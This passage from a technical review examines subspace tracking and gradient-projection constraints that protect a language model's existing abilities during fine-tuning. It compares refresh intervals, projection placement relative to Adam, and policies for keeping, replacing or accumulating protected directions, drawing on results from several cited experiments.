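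The calculation also assumes that averaging reduces noise at the usual rate. If noise shrinks only as w^(−q) for some smaller exponent q, the best window becomes

w = (qσ/δ)^(1/(1 + q))

In Thomas's measurements, q was roughly 1/4 for the tail of a gradient's singular values and about 0.07 for the disagreement between same-step subspaces. The table applies both rates to the same σ and δ.

| Noise shrinks as | Best window | Error at that window |
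|---|---|---|
| w^(−1/2) | 40 steps | 0.12 |
| w^(−1/4) | 48 steps | 0.24 |
| w^(−0.07) | 28 steps | 0.42 |

At the slowest rate, tracking hardly improves on the single estimate's error of 0.50. A longer memory would not help, because it would add more error from lag than it removed from noise. The average gradient of one reference loss should behave like the first row, whereas a subspace of many nearly equal directions may behave like the last row.

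When noise is very strong, a short memory can fail completely. Balzano and colleagues (2018) give a threshold for PETRELS with k = 1, λ = 1 − μ/d and a signal of variance 1. If the vectors have no missing entries, the estimate keeps some relation to the true direction in the long run only if

μ < (2/σ² + 1/2)² − 1/4

where σ is again the noise in each coordinate. For σ = 1 the limit is 6. In 10,000 dimensions the noise is then about 100 times as long as the signal, and λ must exceed 0.9994, a memory of about 1,700 vectors. A tracker that forgets faster ends up with a direction unrelated to the true one.

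### Tracking gradients in language-model training

Subspace tracking was first used in language-model training to save memory and time. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) reports that Adam's two running averages take about 8 GB for every billion weights at standard precision. GaLore reduces this, but it must decompose each gradient matrix each time it refreshes its subspace. *SubTrack++* (Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla, 2025) replaces these decompositions with a method much like GROUSE.

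SubTrack++ computes its first subspace S by decomposing one gradient. After that, at regular intervals, it does the following for each gradient matrix G:

1. Compute the compressed gradient A = SᵀG and the residual R = G − SA.
2. Find the largest singular value s of 2RAᵀ and its singular vectors u and v.
3. Turn the direction Sv, which lies inside the subspace, toward u, which lies outside it, by the angle ηs:

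S ← [cos(ηs) Sv + sin(ηs) u]vᵀ + S(I − vvᵀ)

The last term keeps every other direction of S. GROUSE receives one vector at a time, so its gradient has rank one. But here G has many columns, and the method keeps only the largest component of 2RAᵀ to limit how far the subspace can move. A preprint prints the formula with a sign error that would rotate the subspace away from the residual. The conference slides have the correct sign.

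For an m × n matrix with m ≤ n, GaLore's decomposition takes on the order of nm² operations, while this update takes on the order of mnr, where r is the dimension of the subspace. In an earlier version of the work, training a 3-billion-parameter model took 157 percent longer with GaLore and 31 percent longer with tracking than it did without compression.

SubTrack++ also converts Adam's running averages to the new basis after each subspace update, as LDAdam does, and adds back a rescaled version of the part of the gradient outside the subspace, as Fira does. The table gives the loss of Llama-style models after 10,000 training steps on web text. Online Subspace Descent also updates its subspace from incoming gradients instead of decomposing them.

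| Method | 60M | 350M | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 3.41 | 3.40 | 4.61 | 4.52 | 4.30 |
| GaLore | 4.02 | 3.62 | 6.53 | 6.57 | 5.55 |
| Online Subspace Descent | 4.18 | 4.09 | 6.79 | 6.85 | 5.69 |
| LDAdam | 3.52 | 3.67 | 4.70 | 4.39 | Out of memory |
| SubTrack++ | 3.43 | 3.29 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.62 |

SubTrack++ beat uncompressed training at three of the five sizes in the table and came close at 60M parameters. The billion-parameter models had higher losses than the small ones even without compression, so these runs mostly compare early progress. On the 1B model, SubTrack++ was 43 percent faster and used 14 percent less memory than LDAdam.

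When Rajabi and colleagues used tracking alone on the 1B model, the loss was 6.53, the same as GaLore's. Also converting Adam's averages reduced it to 5.43, restoring the lost gradient instead reduced it to 5.28, and doing both reduced it to 4.51. Tracking made the subspace updates faster, but the lower loss came from the other two parts, which made up for what the subspace missed or disrupted.

The convergence proof assumes that the subspace stays constant throughout training, and Rajabi and colleagues leave the analysis of slowly changing subspaces as an open problem.

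SubTrack++ can add the part of the training gradient outside its subspace back into the update, but a capability constraint does not protect anything outside its own subspace. SubTrack++ also needs no extra computation to get its data, because training already computes the gradient G. A reference gradient requires an extra backward pass, whether the developer gives it to a tracker or uses it directly.

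### When tracking is better than a fresh estimate

A radar operator cannot measure the same moment again, so reducing noise requires combining vectors from different moments, which causes lag. A developer can reduce noise without lag by holding the model's weights fixed and computing reference gradients on as many examples as the budget allows.

Suppose a developer has enough compute to process an average of one batch of reference data per training step, with the same noise and drift rate as in the window calculation. A tracker could use one batch at every step and average the last 40. Its noise would be 0.5/√40 = 0.079, and since its gradients would be about 20 steps old on average, its lag would be about 0.02. Alternatively, the developer could process 40 batches together every 40 steps. The noise would again be 0.079. The lag would be zero right after each refresh and 0.04 just before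 the next one, or 0.02 on average.

Tracking is therefore no more accurate on average than occasional refreshing for the same number of backward passes. Occasional refreshing is also more flexible, because the developer can refresh more often when the weights are changing quickly and less often when they are not.

Tracking saves little computation in the update itself when the protected subspace is small. Sun and colleagues' Gram-Schmidt procedure takes only a few passes over two reference gradients, and GROUSE or PAST would need the same gradients and a similar amount of arithmetic. Tracking could save more for methods that protect hundreds of directions in each weight matrix, where repeated decompositions are slow, but the directions those methods find are also the hardest to reproduce.

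Tracking is more attractive when the developer can reuse estimates from earlier refreshes. Suppose each refresh has a relative error σ, and the true direction moves by a distance D between refreshes. Using only the newest estimate gives a squared error of σ². Averaging it with the previous one halves the squared noise but introduces a lag of D/2, for a squared error of

σ²/2 + D²/4

This is smaller than σ² whenever D < √2σ. With σ = 0.5, averaging the two helps as long as the direction moves less than about 0.7, or roughly 40 degrees, between refreshes.

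Averaging past estimates can reduce the error substantially if refreshes are noisy and rotation is slow. With one batch every 10 steps and the same δ of 0.001, the direction moves by only 0.01 between refreshes. The best window under the formula is then the last eight or nine estimates, and averaging them would reduce the error from about 0.5 to 0.26 without extra backward passes. Sun and colleagues discard their old vectors at each refresh, so they may be missing a similar improvement.

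The developer does not need PAST or GROUSE for this. Those algorithms estimate an unknown subspace from a mixture of signals, but the developer knows which reference set produced each gradient. Keeping a separate running average for each reference set, then applying Gram-Schmidt, would reduce the noise and prevent a strong gradient from obscuring a weak one. If the developer computes the gradient on an entire fixed reference set each time, there is no sampling noise, and averaging in old estimates only adds lag.

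Capability protection also differs from radar in that an error in the protected directions changes which updates the constraint allows. Those updates move the weights, which turns the reference gradient further, whereas a radar's estimate does not move the aircraft. The usual tracking analyses do not cover this feedback because they treat the subspace's movement as independent of the estimate.

### Why a smooth track proves little

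A tracker's output changes gradually even when its input does not. Suppose each new vector points in an independent random direction in a very large space, so that any two are about 90 degrees apart. Averages over 40-step windows that start one step apart share 39 of their 40 vectors. Their cosine is therefore about 39/40, which puts them only about 13 degrees apart even though the input has no stable direction.

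SubTrack++ is even more limited because each update can replace only one direction. If it updated a 512-dimensional subspace every 200 steps, a 10,000-step run would include 50 updates. At least 462 of the original dimensions would remain at the end, so the mean principal angle between the first and last subspaces could not exceed 9 degrees, however far the true gradients had moved.

Smooth updates may still help an optimizer. Rajabi and colleagues compared GaLore with the tracker on the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many local minima. GaLore, whose subspace jumped abruptly, did not reach the lowest point within 100 steps, while the tracker did. This result does not show that the tracker's directions were more accurate.

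A more direct check is the ratio ‖r‖/‖x‖, which closely followed the distance between GROUSE's estimate and the true subspace in Balzano and colleagues' (2010) tests with artificial data. For a reference gradient, this ratio equals √(1 − γ), where γ is the share of energy captured, so it is the same factor that limits the harm of a projected step. But noise in the new gradient also increases the ratio. If the error is as long as the true gradient and perpendicular to it, even a perfect subspace captures only half the noisy gradient's energy, and the ratio is 0.71.

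To check a tracker, a developer should therefore compare it with a fresh gradient from a large set of examples the tracker has not used. Comparing two trackers run on different examples would reveal their noise but not their lag, since both would be out of date in the same way.

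## Experiments that compare fixed and refreshed directions

Researchers can test whether refreshing matters by training the same model several times and changing only the refresh interval. Sun and colleagues did this for safety training and found that a fixed constraint failed to protect factual recall. Ma and colleagues did it for a model learning a new task. In their runs, the refresh interval mattered far less than whether the projection came before or after Adam.

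### Refresh intervals in safety training

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reference gradients that they either computed once at the start or re-estimated at one of three intervals. The third column shows the number of times they estimated the reference gradients in each run, including the first.

| Training | Refresh interval | Estimates | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject |
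|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| DPO | No protection | 0 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 | 63.60 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 1 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| DPO | 10 steps | 8 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
| DPO | 5 steps | 16 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| DPO | 2 steps | 39 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 | 80.59 |
| SFT | No protection | 0 | 0.79 | 72.00 | 57.30 | 90.48 |
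| SFT | Never refreshed | 1 | 1.02 | 73.29 | 58.04 | 89.04 |
| SFT | 30 steps | 8 | 3.61 | 73.21 | 63.03 | 87.43 |
| SFT | 15 steps | 16 | 3.56 | 72.29 | 64.14 | 87.69 |
| SFT | 5 steps | 47 | 3.68 | 71.36 | 61.92 | 89.76 |

Refreshing the directions had its clearest effect on SimpleQA. Unprotected DPO cut the score by more than half, and a constraint fixed at the start did nothing to prevent this. Refreshing every 10 steps recovered about three quarters of the loss, and refreshing every 5 steps recovered all of it. In SFT, the fixed constraint recovered only 9 percent of the loss. Refreshing every 30 steps recovered all of it, and shorter intervals added almost nothing.

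SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the low scores of 1.50 and 3.35 correspond to 65 and 145 correct answers. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of reference examples in DPO between 50 and 200, the number of correct answers stayed between 140 and 146. Refreshing has a much larger effect than changing the number of examples.

MMLU showed the opposite trend. In both DPO and SFT, it was highest among the protected runs when the constraint was fixed, and it fell each time the refresh interval got shorter. The spacing of the scores suggests a sample of 1,400 questions, which would make the largest gap in DPO 36 questions. Chance could produce a gap of that size, but it is less likely to produce the same ordering in both kinds of training. Unprotected DPO hardly lowered MMLU, so any constraint had little loss to prevent there.

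The IFEval score was also lower when DPO refreshed the directions every 2 steps than when it refreshed them every 5 steps or used no protection. The scores for the two refresh intervals differ by only 19 of the test's 541 prompts. Changing the number of reference examples shifted the score by as many as 17 prompts, with no consistent trend, so this drop may be noise.

In DPO, refreshing the directions every 2 steps made the model refuse harmful requests on StrongReject much more reliably than refreshing every 10 steps or never. The first-order theory doesn't predict this improvement, because for a plain gradient step, projection can only slow the fall in the alignment loss. SFT showed no such trend.

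Sun and colleagues report no error bars and mention no repeated runs with different random seeds. Small differences between neighboring rows are therefore weak evidence about which refresh interval is best.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because each refresh computes the gradients at the current weights and draws a new random batch of reference examples. The fixed constraint relied on one batch from each reference set for the whole run, so an unlucky draw could have weakened it from the start. Factual recall fell in both DPO and SFT, which makes an unlucky draw less likely to be the explanation. A control run could separate the two effects by drawing new batches at the usual interval but always computing the gradients at the original weights. If that run lost as much factual recall as the fixed one, staleness would be the better explanation.

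### What runs of 78 and 234 steps can show

The DPO runs lasted only about 78 steps and the SFT runs about 234, so a direction could be at most 77 steps old in DPO and 233 in SFT.

The learning-rate schedule further limited how far the weights could move in these short runs. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell toward zero along a cosine curve. Its average was about half its peak, so the SFT runs were equivalent to about 117 steps at the peak rate and the DPO runs to about 39. The last fifth of each run contributed less than 2 percent of the summed learning rate, so a direction estimated late in training had little chance to become outdated.

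These results are good evidence that a fixed gradient constraint can fail early. If staleness was the cause, a developer can't assume a constraint is safe just because the run is short.

The results don't show which refresh interval would work in a run of thousands of steps. A long RL run often keeps its learning rate nearly constant, so the weights may move much further between refreshes than they did here, or less far if the rate is lower. The weights could move as far in 30 steps of one run as in 5 or 300 steps of another.

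Slow losses can also go unnoticed in short runs. Half a point on MMLU is seven questions in a sample of 1,400, too few to detect in a single comparison. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of steps, half a point after 234 steps would become more than ten points after 5,000. The loss might instead level off, but these experiments can't distinguish the two cases.

### Refresh interval and number of examples

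Ma and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to label the sentiment of movie reviews with a code letter. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form, and ran every setting for 128 steps with each of eight random seeds. They measured forgetting on questions that each model had answered correctly before training. Mistral had 23 such questions, mostly about following a required format, and Qwen had 17, nearly all arithmetic.

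The experiment tested every combination of two refresh intervals (1 and 8 steps) and two reference set sizes (12 and 48 examples). After Adam computed each update, the projection removed any part that would raise the reference loss. It changed the update in 69 percent of Mistral's steps and 47 percent of Qwen's. All 8,192 updates across the 64 projected runs satisfied the constraint to within a small numerical tolerance.

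The loss columns show how far the loss on a separate set of old examples was above its starting value, averaged over the run.

| Refresh interval | Reference examples | Mistral: old answers kept | Mistral: average rise in loss | Qwen: average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 3.26% | 0.740 | 0.023 |
| 8 steps | 12 | 3.80% | 0.435 | −0.004 |
| 1 step | 12 | 3.80% | 0.288 | −0.008 |
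| 8 steps | 48 | 4.35% | 0.407 | −0.017 |
| 1 step | 48 | 4.35% | 0.288 | −0.029 |

Mistral lost nearly all its old answers in every setting. Over eight seeds, it kept seven or eight of 184 answers in each setting with projection, compared with six without protection. Qwen kept at least 99 percent even without protection, so we can't tell from its results whether projection preserves answers. The questions differed between the two models, so we also can't conclude that Qwen inherently forgets less.

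The loss is more informative. With 12 examples, refreshing at every step instead of every 8 steps lowered Mistral's average rise in loss by 0.147, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.346 to an increase of 0.052. The reduction on Qwen was 0.004, and its interval also included zero. With a refresh every 8 steps, increasing the reference set from 12 to 48 examples lowered the average rise by 0.028 on Mistral, with a very wide interval, and by 0.013 on Qwen, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.020. Only the effect of more examples on Qwen remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

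Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of refreshing on individual steps. At five points in each run that refreshed every 8 steps, they projected Adam's proposed update twice from the same weights, once with a gradient seven steps old and once with a fresh one. On Mistral, the fresh gradient improved the change in loss at that step by 0.014 with 12 examples and by 0.013 with 48, and the improvement appeared in all eight seeds. Qwen showed no clear difference. Staleness therefore measurably harmed Mistral, although removing it didn't preserve the model's answers.

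The size of each term in their loss decomposition helps explain why. Each term is a sum over a whole Mistral run, measured on 12 old examples that the constraint never used. Without protection, the total was 1.56.

| Refresh interval | Reference examples | Cached constraint | Staleness | Mismatch | Remainder | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 12 | −2.10 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
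| 1 step | 12 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 8 steps | 48 | −0.94 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 1 step | 48 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

Staleness was the largest harmful term when the refresh interval was 8 steps. But with 12 examples, eliminating the entire staleness term of 1.94 improved the total by only 0.37. Calculated with the old gradients, the updates lowered the reference loss by 2.10, but most of that reduction did not occur. The staleness term corrects for this error, so the two terms must be interpreted together. Their sum was −0.17 with a refresh every 8 steps and −0.52 with a refresh at every step, so refreshing more often did help, but by much less than 1.94.

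With 48 examples and a refresh at every step, the average loss on the 12 old examples hardly changed, but Mistral kept only 4.35 percent of its answers. An average can stay the same while some examples get worse and others improve. On a larger hidden test, the loss rose by 0.32.

### Projecting before or after Adam

In the same set of runs, Ma and colleagues tested another method that kept 96.20 percent of Mistral's old answers. Like the failed method, it refreshed its directions at every step. The two main differences were that it projected the gradient before Adam and used a separate constraint for each kind of ability. Ma and colleagues ran another experiment on Mistral to separate the effects of these two differences.

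Every projected run used 48 reference examples, 12 each for facts, formatting, translation and arithmetic, and refreshed its gradients at every step. Some runs protected the average of all 48 gradients, while others protected the average for each of the four categories separately. Ma and colleagues scored the models on the original 23 questions and, under a stricter rule, on 120 new ones. On the original questions, the model generated only as many tokens as the correct answer contained, so anything it might have added afterward didn't affect the score. On the new ones, it had to give exactly the right answer and then stop. The starting model scored 100 percent on both sets.

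| Constraint | Projection | Original questions | Stricter questions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
| One average gradient | Before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| One average gradient | After Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Four separate gradients | Before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Four separate gradients | After Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |

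Averaged over both kinds of constraint, applying the projection after Adam instead of before it lowered scores by 58 points on the original questions (95 percent interval 48 to 69) and 52 points on the stricter ones (27 to 77). Separate constraints raised scores by an average of 31 points on the original questions and 22 points on the stricter ones. On the original questions, nearly all of that gain came in runs with the projection after Adam, because runs with the projection before Adam already scored close to 100 percent.

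The wrong answers suggest that Mistral had extended its new habit of answering with sentiment codes to unrelated questions. On the stricter test, 886 of the 960 answers from unprotected runs began with a sentiment code. For example, when asked to compute 101 + 13, one model answered "B". The count was 879 in runs that projected the average gradient after Adam and 348 in runs that projected it before.

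The advantage of projecting first is surprising, because Adam's uneven rescaling can then put back part of what the projection removed. The small test by Chavan and colleagues favored projecting after Adam, but they blocked almost every direction in each weight matrix, which makes large leaks from this rescaling likely, while Ma and colleagues blocked at most four directions.

A single step doesn't explain the difference either. Ma and colleagues started all four methods from the same weights, batch and optimizer memory, taken from an unprotected run. After one step with an average gradient, the loss on 12 old examples fell by 0.012 when the projection came before Adam and by 0.015 when it came after. Projecting first was no better at that point, so its advantage must have built up over many steps.

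One possible reason is the order of averaging and projection. The constraint is one-sided, so it blocks changes that would raise the reference loss but allows those that would lower it. Suppose four successive gradients would change the reference loss by +3, −1, +1 and −3. Projecting each gradient first turns these changes into 0, −1, 0 and −3. Momentum then averages them to −1, so the update lowers the reference loss. If momentum averages the original gradients first, the result is 0 and the projection removes nothing. This calculation gives all four gradients equal weight and ignores Adam's rescaling, but it fits the measured losses. With one average gradient, the loss on old examples averaged 0.161 below its starting value when the projection came before Adam and 0.306 above it when the projection came after.

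If this explanation is right, the advantage may not apply to Sun and colleagues' method, which removes helpful components as well as harmful ones. With that method, all four changes in the example would become zero, whichever operation came first.

The results also varied widely from seed to seed. With one average gradient projected before Adam, scores on the stricter questions ranged from 0 to 89 percent across eight seeds. One run per setting could easily have produced the wrong ranking of methods on this test.

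The stopping point also mattered, because the method would have looked like a failure if the experiment had ended at step 64. In the same setting, average accuracy on the original questions dropped to 30 percent after 16 steps and was only 37 percent after 64, then recovered to 98 percent by step 128.

### How much of the forgetting staleness explains

Every run in the placement experiment used fresh gradients, yet the share of original answers that the model kept ranged from 7 to 98 percent. Staleness therefore can't explain why the projection after Adam failed. Possible causes include the optimizer's memory, the reference data, the curvature of the loss, and the gap between a low average loss and a correct answer.

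Earlier runs by Ma and colleagues support this conclusion. They refreshed the gradient every 8 steps, so it was usually out of date, but projecting before Adam still kept 84.24 percent of Mistral's original answers. Projecting after Adam kept 2.72 percent. An outdated constraint before Adam therefore did far better than an up-to-date one after it, although the two results come from separate experiments with slightly different training settings.

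Ma and colleagues also got fairly good results with a constraint they never refreshed. They adapted a method called PEGP, which removes the part of each LoRA gradient that lies along the strong directions of a layer's inputs. They computed those directions once, before training, and the method kept 78.80 percent of Mistral's original answers. This fits the argument that activation constraints stay effective longer than gradient constraints, though PEGP also projects before Adam, which may account for much of its success.

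But staleness was common in these experiments. In the earlier runs, which also included a third model, OLMo-2-7B, Ma and colleagues checked 609 steps where a projection using a seven-step-old gradient had changed the update. In 505 of them, a fresh gradient showed that the projected update would still raise the reference loss to first order. The old gradient was the same age in every check, so the results don't show how quickly the problem developed.

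The two groups also tested different ranges of refresh intervals. Ma and colleagues compared intervals of 1 and 8 steps but never tested a reference gradient fixed for the whole run. Sun and colleagues found that refreshing at even the longest interval they tried gave most of the improvement on SimpleQA. Both sets of results are compatible with the idea that a constraint for keeping old abilities must be refreshed occasionally but gains little from very frequent refreshing. They don't establish this, because the groups used different tasks, learning rates and kinds of constraint.

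### Refresh tests on other subspaces

Other language-model experiments have varied the refresh interval, but for different kinds of directions. Ouyang and colleagues found that more frequent refreshing improved accuracy, but they refreshed the subspace in which an optimizer learns, so their result doesn't show that a protected ability would benefit too. Chavan and colleagues protected the leading singular directions of the weights, and in many of their runs more frequent refreshing improved learning of the new task but somewhat weakened older abilities.

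## What a refreshed constraint protects

Frequent refreshing can weaken older abilities because a refresh can change what the constraint protects. Whether it does depends on what the developer recomputes.

### Small losses between refreshes

Sun and colleagues use the same reference datasets at every refresh, so the reference loss keeps measuring the same ability. But the constraint only limits further change from the current loss, regardless of how low the loss was at the start. Because their projection also removes helpful components, it blocks the steps that would most directly bring the loss back down.

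Even tiny increases in reference loss add up, as in the two-weight model of Ma and colleagues, where the loss is (x² + y²)/2 and the weights start at (1, 0). Suppose each step now has a fixed length of 0.02 and the developer refreshes the cached gradient every 5 steps. Before the next refresh, the weights move 0.1 at right angles to that gradient. This adds 0.1² = 0.01 to their squared distance from the origin and raises the loss by 0.005.

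The loss reaches 0.55 after 50 steps and 1.00, twice its starting value, after 500. No block of 5 steps raised it by more than 1 percent, and every update satisfied the latest constraint exactly. Refreshing at every step would slow the rise fivefold, to a loss of 0.60 after 500 steps, but would not reverse it. A developer who compares the model only with its state at the previous refresh could miss the trend.

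Model editing has the same problem. *LyapLock* (2025) reports that damage to preserved knowledge accumulates over successive edits until the model collapses. The method caps the long-term loss and keeps a running total of the excess, which affects how strongly each new edit must favor preservation.

Undoing a loss requires a step down the gradient of the reference loss. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, supplies one. Ma and colleagues compare a training step with and without replay from the same weights. Let g₀ be the gradient of the old loss, η the learning rate, λ the weight given to replay, and P a fixed positive definite matrix that rescales the gradient. To first order, replay changes the old loss by an extra

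−ηλ g₀ᵀPg₀

which is negative whenever g₀ is nonzero. A projection has no such term.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, tested a more direct repair on small networks. After each update, two correction steps returned the network's outputs on 24 stored examples to their original values. Forgetting on those examples was about 10⁻¹⁴ at every step size, compared with 0.17 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.0015 at 0.02 with projection alone. But with the correction, the loss on other examples from the old task was still between 0.15 and 0.26, so an exact repair on the reference data did not fully restore the ability.

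Even without repair, refreshing the basis can prevent far more forgetting than keeping an old one. Another of Störk's tests compared a frozen protected basis with one re-estimated at every step, keeping the total distance the weights traveled the same at each step size. As the step size fell from 0.1 to 0.003, forgetting with the fresh basis fell from 0.134 to 0.00003. With the frozen basis, it leveled off near 0.5 because smaller steps do not correct an outdated direction.

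Errors in the estimated basis cause a slow leak of their own. Suppose the largest principal angle between the estimated and true protected subspaces is ε, and the training gradient contains random noise of variance σ². For a model that starts at the old task's optimum, Störk derives an expected rise in the old loss after t steps of about

½ η²σ² t r sin² ε

where r is the number of protected dimensions. With η = 0.01, σ = 1, r = 4 and an error of 10 degrees, the rise is 0.006 after 1,000 steps and 0.012 after 2,000. In simulations the measured loss was 5 to 7 percent above the formula.

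The formula covers only random noise. The harm from a steady push in the leaking direction grows with the square of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, a steady push one-tenth as strong as the noise would have done ten times as much harm as the noise.

### Leading directions of the changed weights

Chavan and colleagues' method, Subspace Tuning, protects the leading 99 percent of each weight matrix's input and output directions. In the basic version, these directions come from the original weights and never change. A refresh decomposes the current weights instead, so the method then protects the directions that are strongest in those weights.

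Suppose a weight matrix has three singular directions with strengths 5, 2 and 1, and the method protects the strongest two. Training can change only the third, and raises its strength from 1 to 3. A refresh now protects the directions with strengths 5 and 3 and leaves the one with strength 2 unprotected. Training has not yet changed that direction, but the next update may, and an old ability may depend on it.

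This kind of swap is easy when a method protects almost every direction. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, Subspace Tuning leaves 41 directions free on each side, and the weakest protected directions are barely stronger than the free ones, so a little training can reverse their order. Each refresh can release at most 41 of the original directions, but a 1,000-step run that refreshes every 10 steps does so about 100 times, which is enough in principle to release every original direction at some point.

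Chavan and colleagues give a similar explanation. As the singular vectors rotate, a direction in the original basis can end up partly in a later free space. The method then preserves a series of updated subspaces instead of the pretrained one. As in GCPO, protected directions cannot rotate between refreshes, so they must first lose protection through changes in rank, after which training can rotate them.

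They tested this on Qwen3-8B, training it separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table averages results over the four subjects. General ability is the mean score on GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K, IFEval and the coding test HumanEval.

| Training | General ability | New task |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 37.6 | 75.8 |
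| Subspace Tuning, never refreshed | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Subspace Tuning, refreshed every 100 steps | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Subspace Tuning, refreshed every 10 steps | 74.9 | 79.5 |

Refreshing every 10 steps raised scores on the new tasks by 3.8 points compared with never refreshing, but lowered general ability by almost 5 points. GPQA accounted for nearly half of that drop. After training on finance, for example, the GPQA score was 62.6 without refreshing and 40.4 with a refresh every 10 steps. All three versions still kept far more general ability than ordinary SFT.

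The small difference between never refreshing and refreshing every 100 steps may not be real. The main results list the same five general scores for both settings in science, which looks like a copying error. Another table gives averages of 78.9 and 79.7 for what appear to be the same runs. With those numbers, the gap in the four-subject average shrinks to less than 0.2 points.

How much general ability a model loses with frequent refreshing also depends on the training data. On science, with models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, refreshing every 10 steps changed general ability by between −1.8 and +1.3 points. Chavan and colleagues also combined Subspace Tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from data closer to its own way of writing. With this combination, refreshing every 10 steps lowered general ability by only 1.5 points across the four subjects and raised scores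 on the new tasks by 4.2. Newly freed directions may do less harm when the training data create less pressure to change them.

When Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on finance, pathology and science in sequence, more frequent refreshing improved the skill in training but slightly weakened the skills learned earlier. Refreshing can protect directions that the previous skill strengthened before the model trains on the next one, but the extra freedom to learn apparently outweighed any added protection.

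Even the original leading directions may be a poor guide to what a particular ability depends on. Zhou and Xie (2026) argue in *Fora* that these directions show where a weight matrix is large, while an ability may rely on weaker ones. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B to parse the meaning of sentences, its perplexity on translation rose from 4.35 to 4.86 even with the leading weight directions protected, which was no better than training without protection. Protecting directions taken from the layers' inputs during translation kept perplexity at 4.39, with the same accuracy on the new task. The choice of directions matters less when 99 percent of them are protected, as in Subspace Tuning.

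Activation constraints can drift in a similar way if the developer refreshes them. If the developer records the reference inputs again at step t, as a matrix Kₜ, requiring ΔKₜ = 0 preserves the layer's current outputs WₜKₜ, including any errors that have already accumulated. The constraint no longer uses the original outputs W₀K₀.

The same choice arises in some RL methods, which penalize the model's outputs to keep it close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that long runs sometimes stalled or suddenly got worse, and that replacing the reference with a more recent copy of the model and clearing the optimizer's memory restored progress. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that repeated resets can preserve the base model's coverage, meaning its ability to produce a range of correct answers, if training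 solves each stage accurately enough. The guarantee covers correct answers to the RL task but not unrelated abilities.

### Keeping every old direction

A developer can also keep all the old directions and add new ones at each refresh. Gradient projection memory works this way across tasks. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) describes a version that stores gradient directions. If B is the stored basis and G a matrix of new gradients, the method first removes what B already covers:

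G⊥ = (I − BBᵀ)G

It then adds the leading directions of G⊥ until the old and new directions together capture 95 percent of the energy of G.

With this threshold, the method adds nothing when a single direction has turned by 10 degrees, because the old direction still captures 97 percent of the new one's energy. At 20 degrees the old direction captures only 88 percent, so the method stores a second one. If the direction keeps turning into new dimensions, the stored basis keeps growing, even though the ability needs only one direction at a time.

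Störk tested this in a simulated 60-dimensional space, where a subspace of about four dimensions rotated at every step. The accumulating method treated each rotated copy as new, so its basis grew steadily until it filled all 60 dimensions and left no room for learning. The alternative, a recursive estimate, used a forgetting factor, as many trackers do, to find the leading directions of the network's recent output gradients. Its basis stayed at about four dimensions and left 93 percent of the space free.

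The recursive estimate also followed the moving subspace better than a tracker that takes steps on the Grassmannian, as GROUSE does. The recursive estimate scored about 1.0 on how well its basis matched the current subspace, while the Grassmannian tracker scored about 0.5. In a separate test with a rotating subspace, the recursive estimate averaged only 0.85 over ten runs.

This small synthetic test rotates the subspace by design, so it gives little evidence about how fast a language model's directions move. It also measures free space and tracking accuracy, not whether the network kept its old skills. Dropping the old copies is harmless if all the rotated copies serve the same ability, but if some serve separate abilities that the model still needs, a fading estimate will eventually leave those abilities unprotected.

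Störk's runs with Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, gave mixed results. When the model learned four dissimilar kinds of text in turn, its loss on earlier text rose by 1.70 with a method that used the recursive estimate, 2.10 with accumulated directions, and 4.68 without protection. When the four kinds of text were similar, the loss rose by 0.34 with the recursive method and 0.03 with accumulated directions. These were single runs, and the recursive method also left directions unprotected by design when it classified tasks as similar, so the results don't isolate the effect of tracking.

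How quickly accumulation becomes a problem depends on the kind of direction. A layer with 4,096 inputs would have no free input directions left after about 100 refreshes if each refresh added 40. In a model with 7 billion weights, adding two reference gradients per refresh would never fill the space in practice, but storage would run out. Each gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per entry, so 200 refreshes would produce 400 vectors, or 5.6 TB.

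Several methods relax the constraint so that space for new learning doesn't run out. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a group of them as attempts to restore the learning ability that strict projection removes. *SplitLoRA* (2025) chooses the size of the free space that minimizes the sum of the estimated harm to old tasks and the estimated learning lost on the new one.

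### Choosing between keeping, replacing and accumulating

In the two-weight example, after 500 steps with a refresh every 5 steps, replacing the gradient gives a loss of 1.00. Keeping the first gradient moves the weights in a straight line to (1, 10), where the loss is 50.5. Accumulating gradients holds the loss at 0.505, but only because the first two gradients span the whole plane and training stops after 5 steps.

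| Policy | What it preserves | Cost in ability to learn | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first estimate | The original model's behavior, as far as the first directions still describe it | Constant | The weights move little, or the directions come from the original weights or from nearly exact activation constraints |
| Replace it at each refresh | The current value of the reference loss, or the strongest parts of the current weights | Constant, though newly freed directions can aid learning | The reference gradient turns, or the developer wants to protect the changed model |
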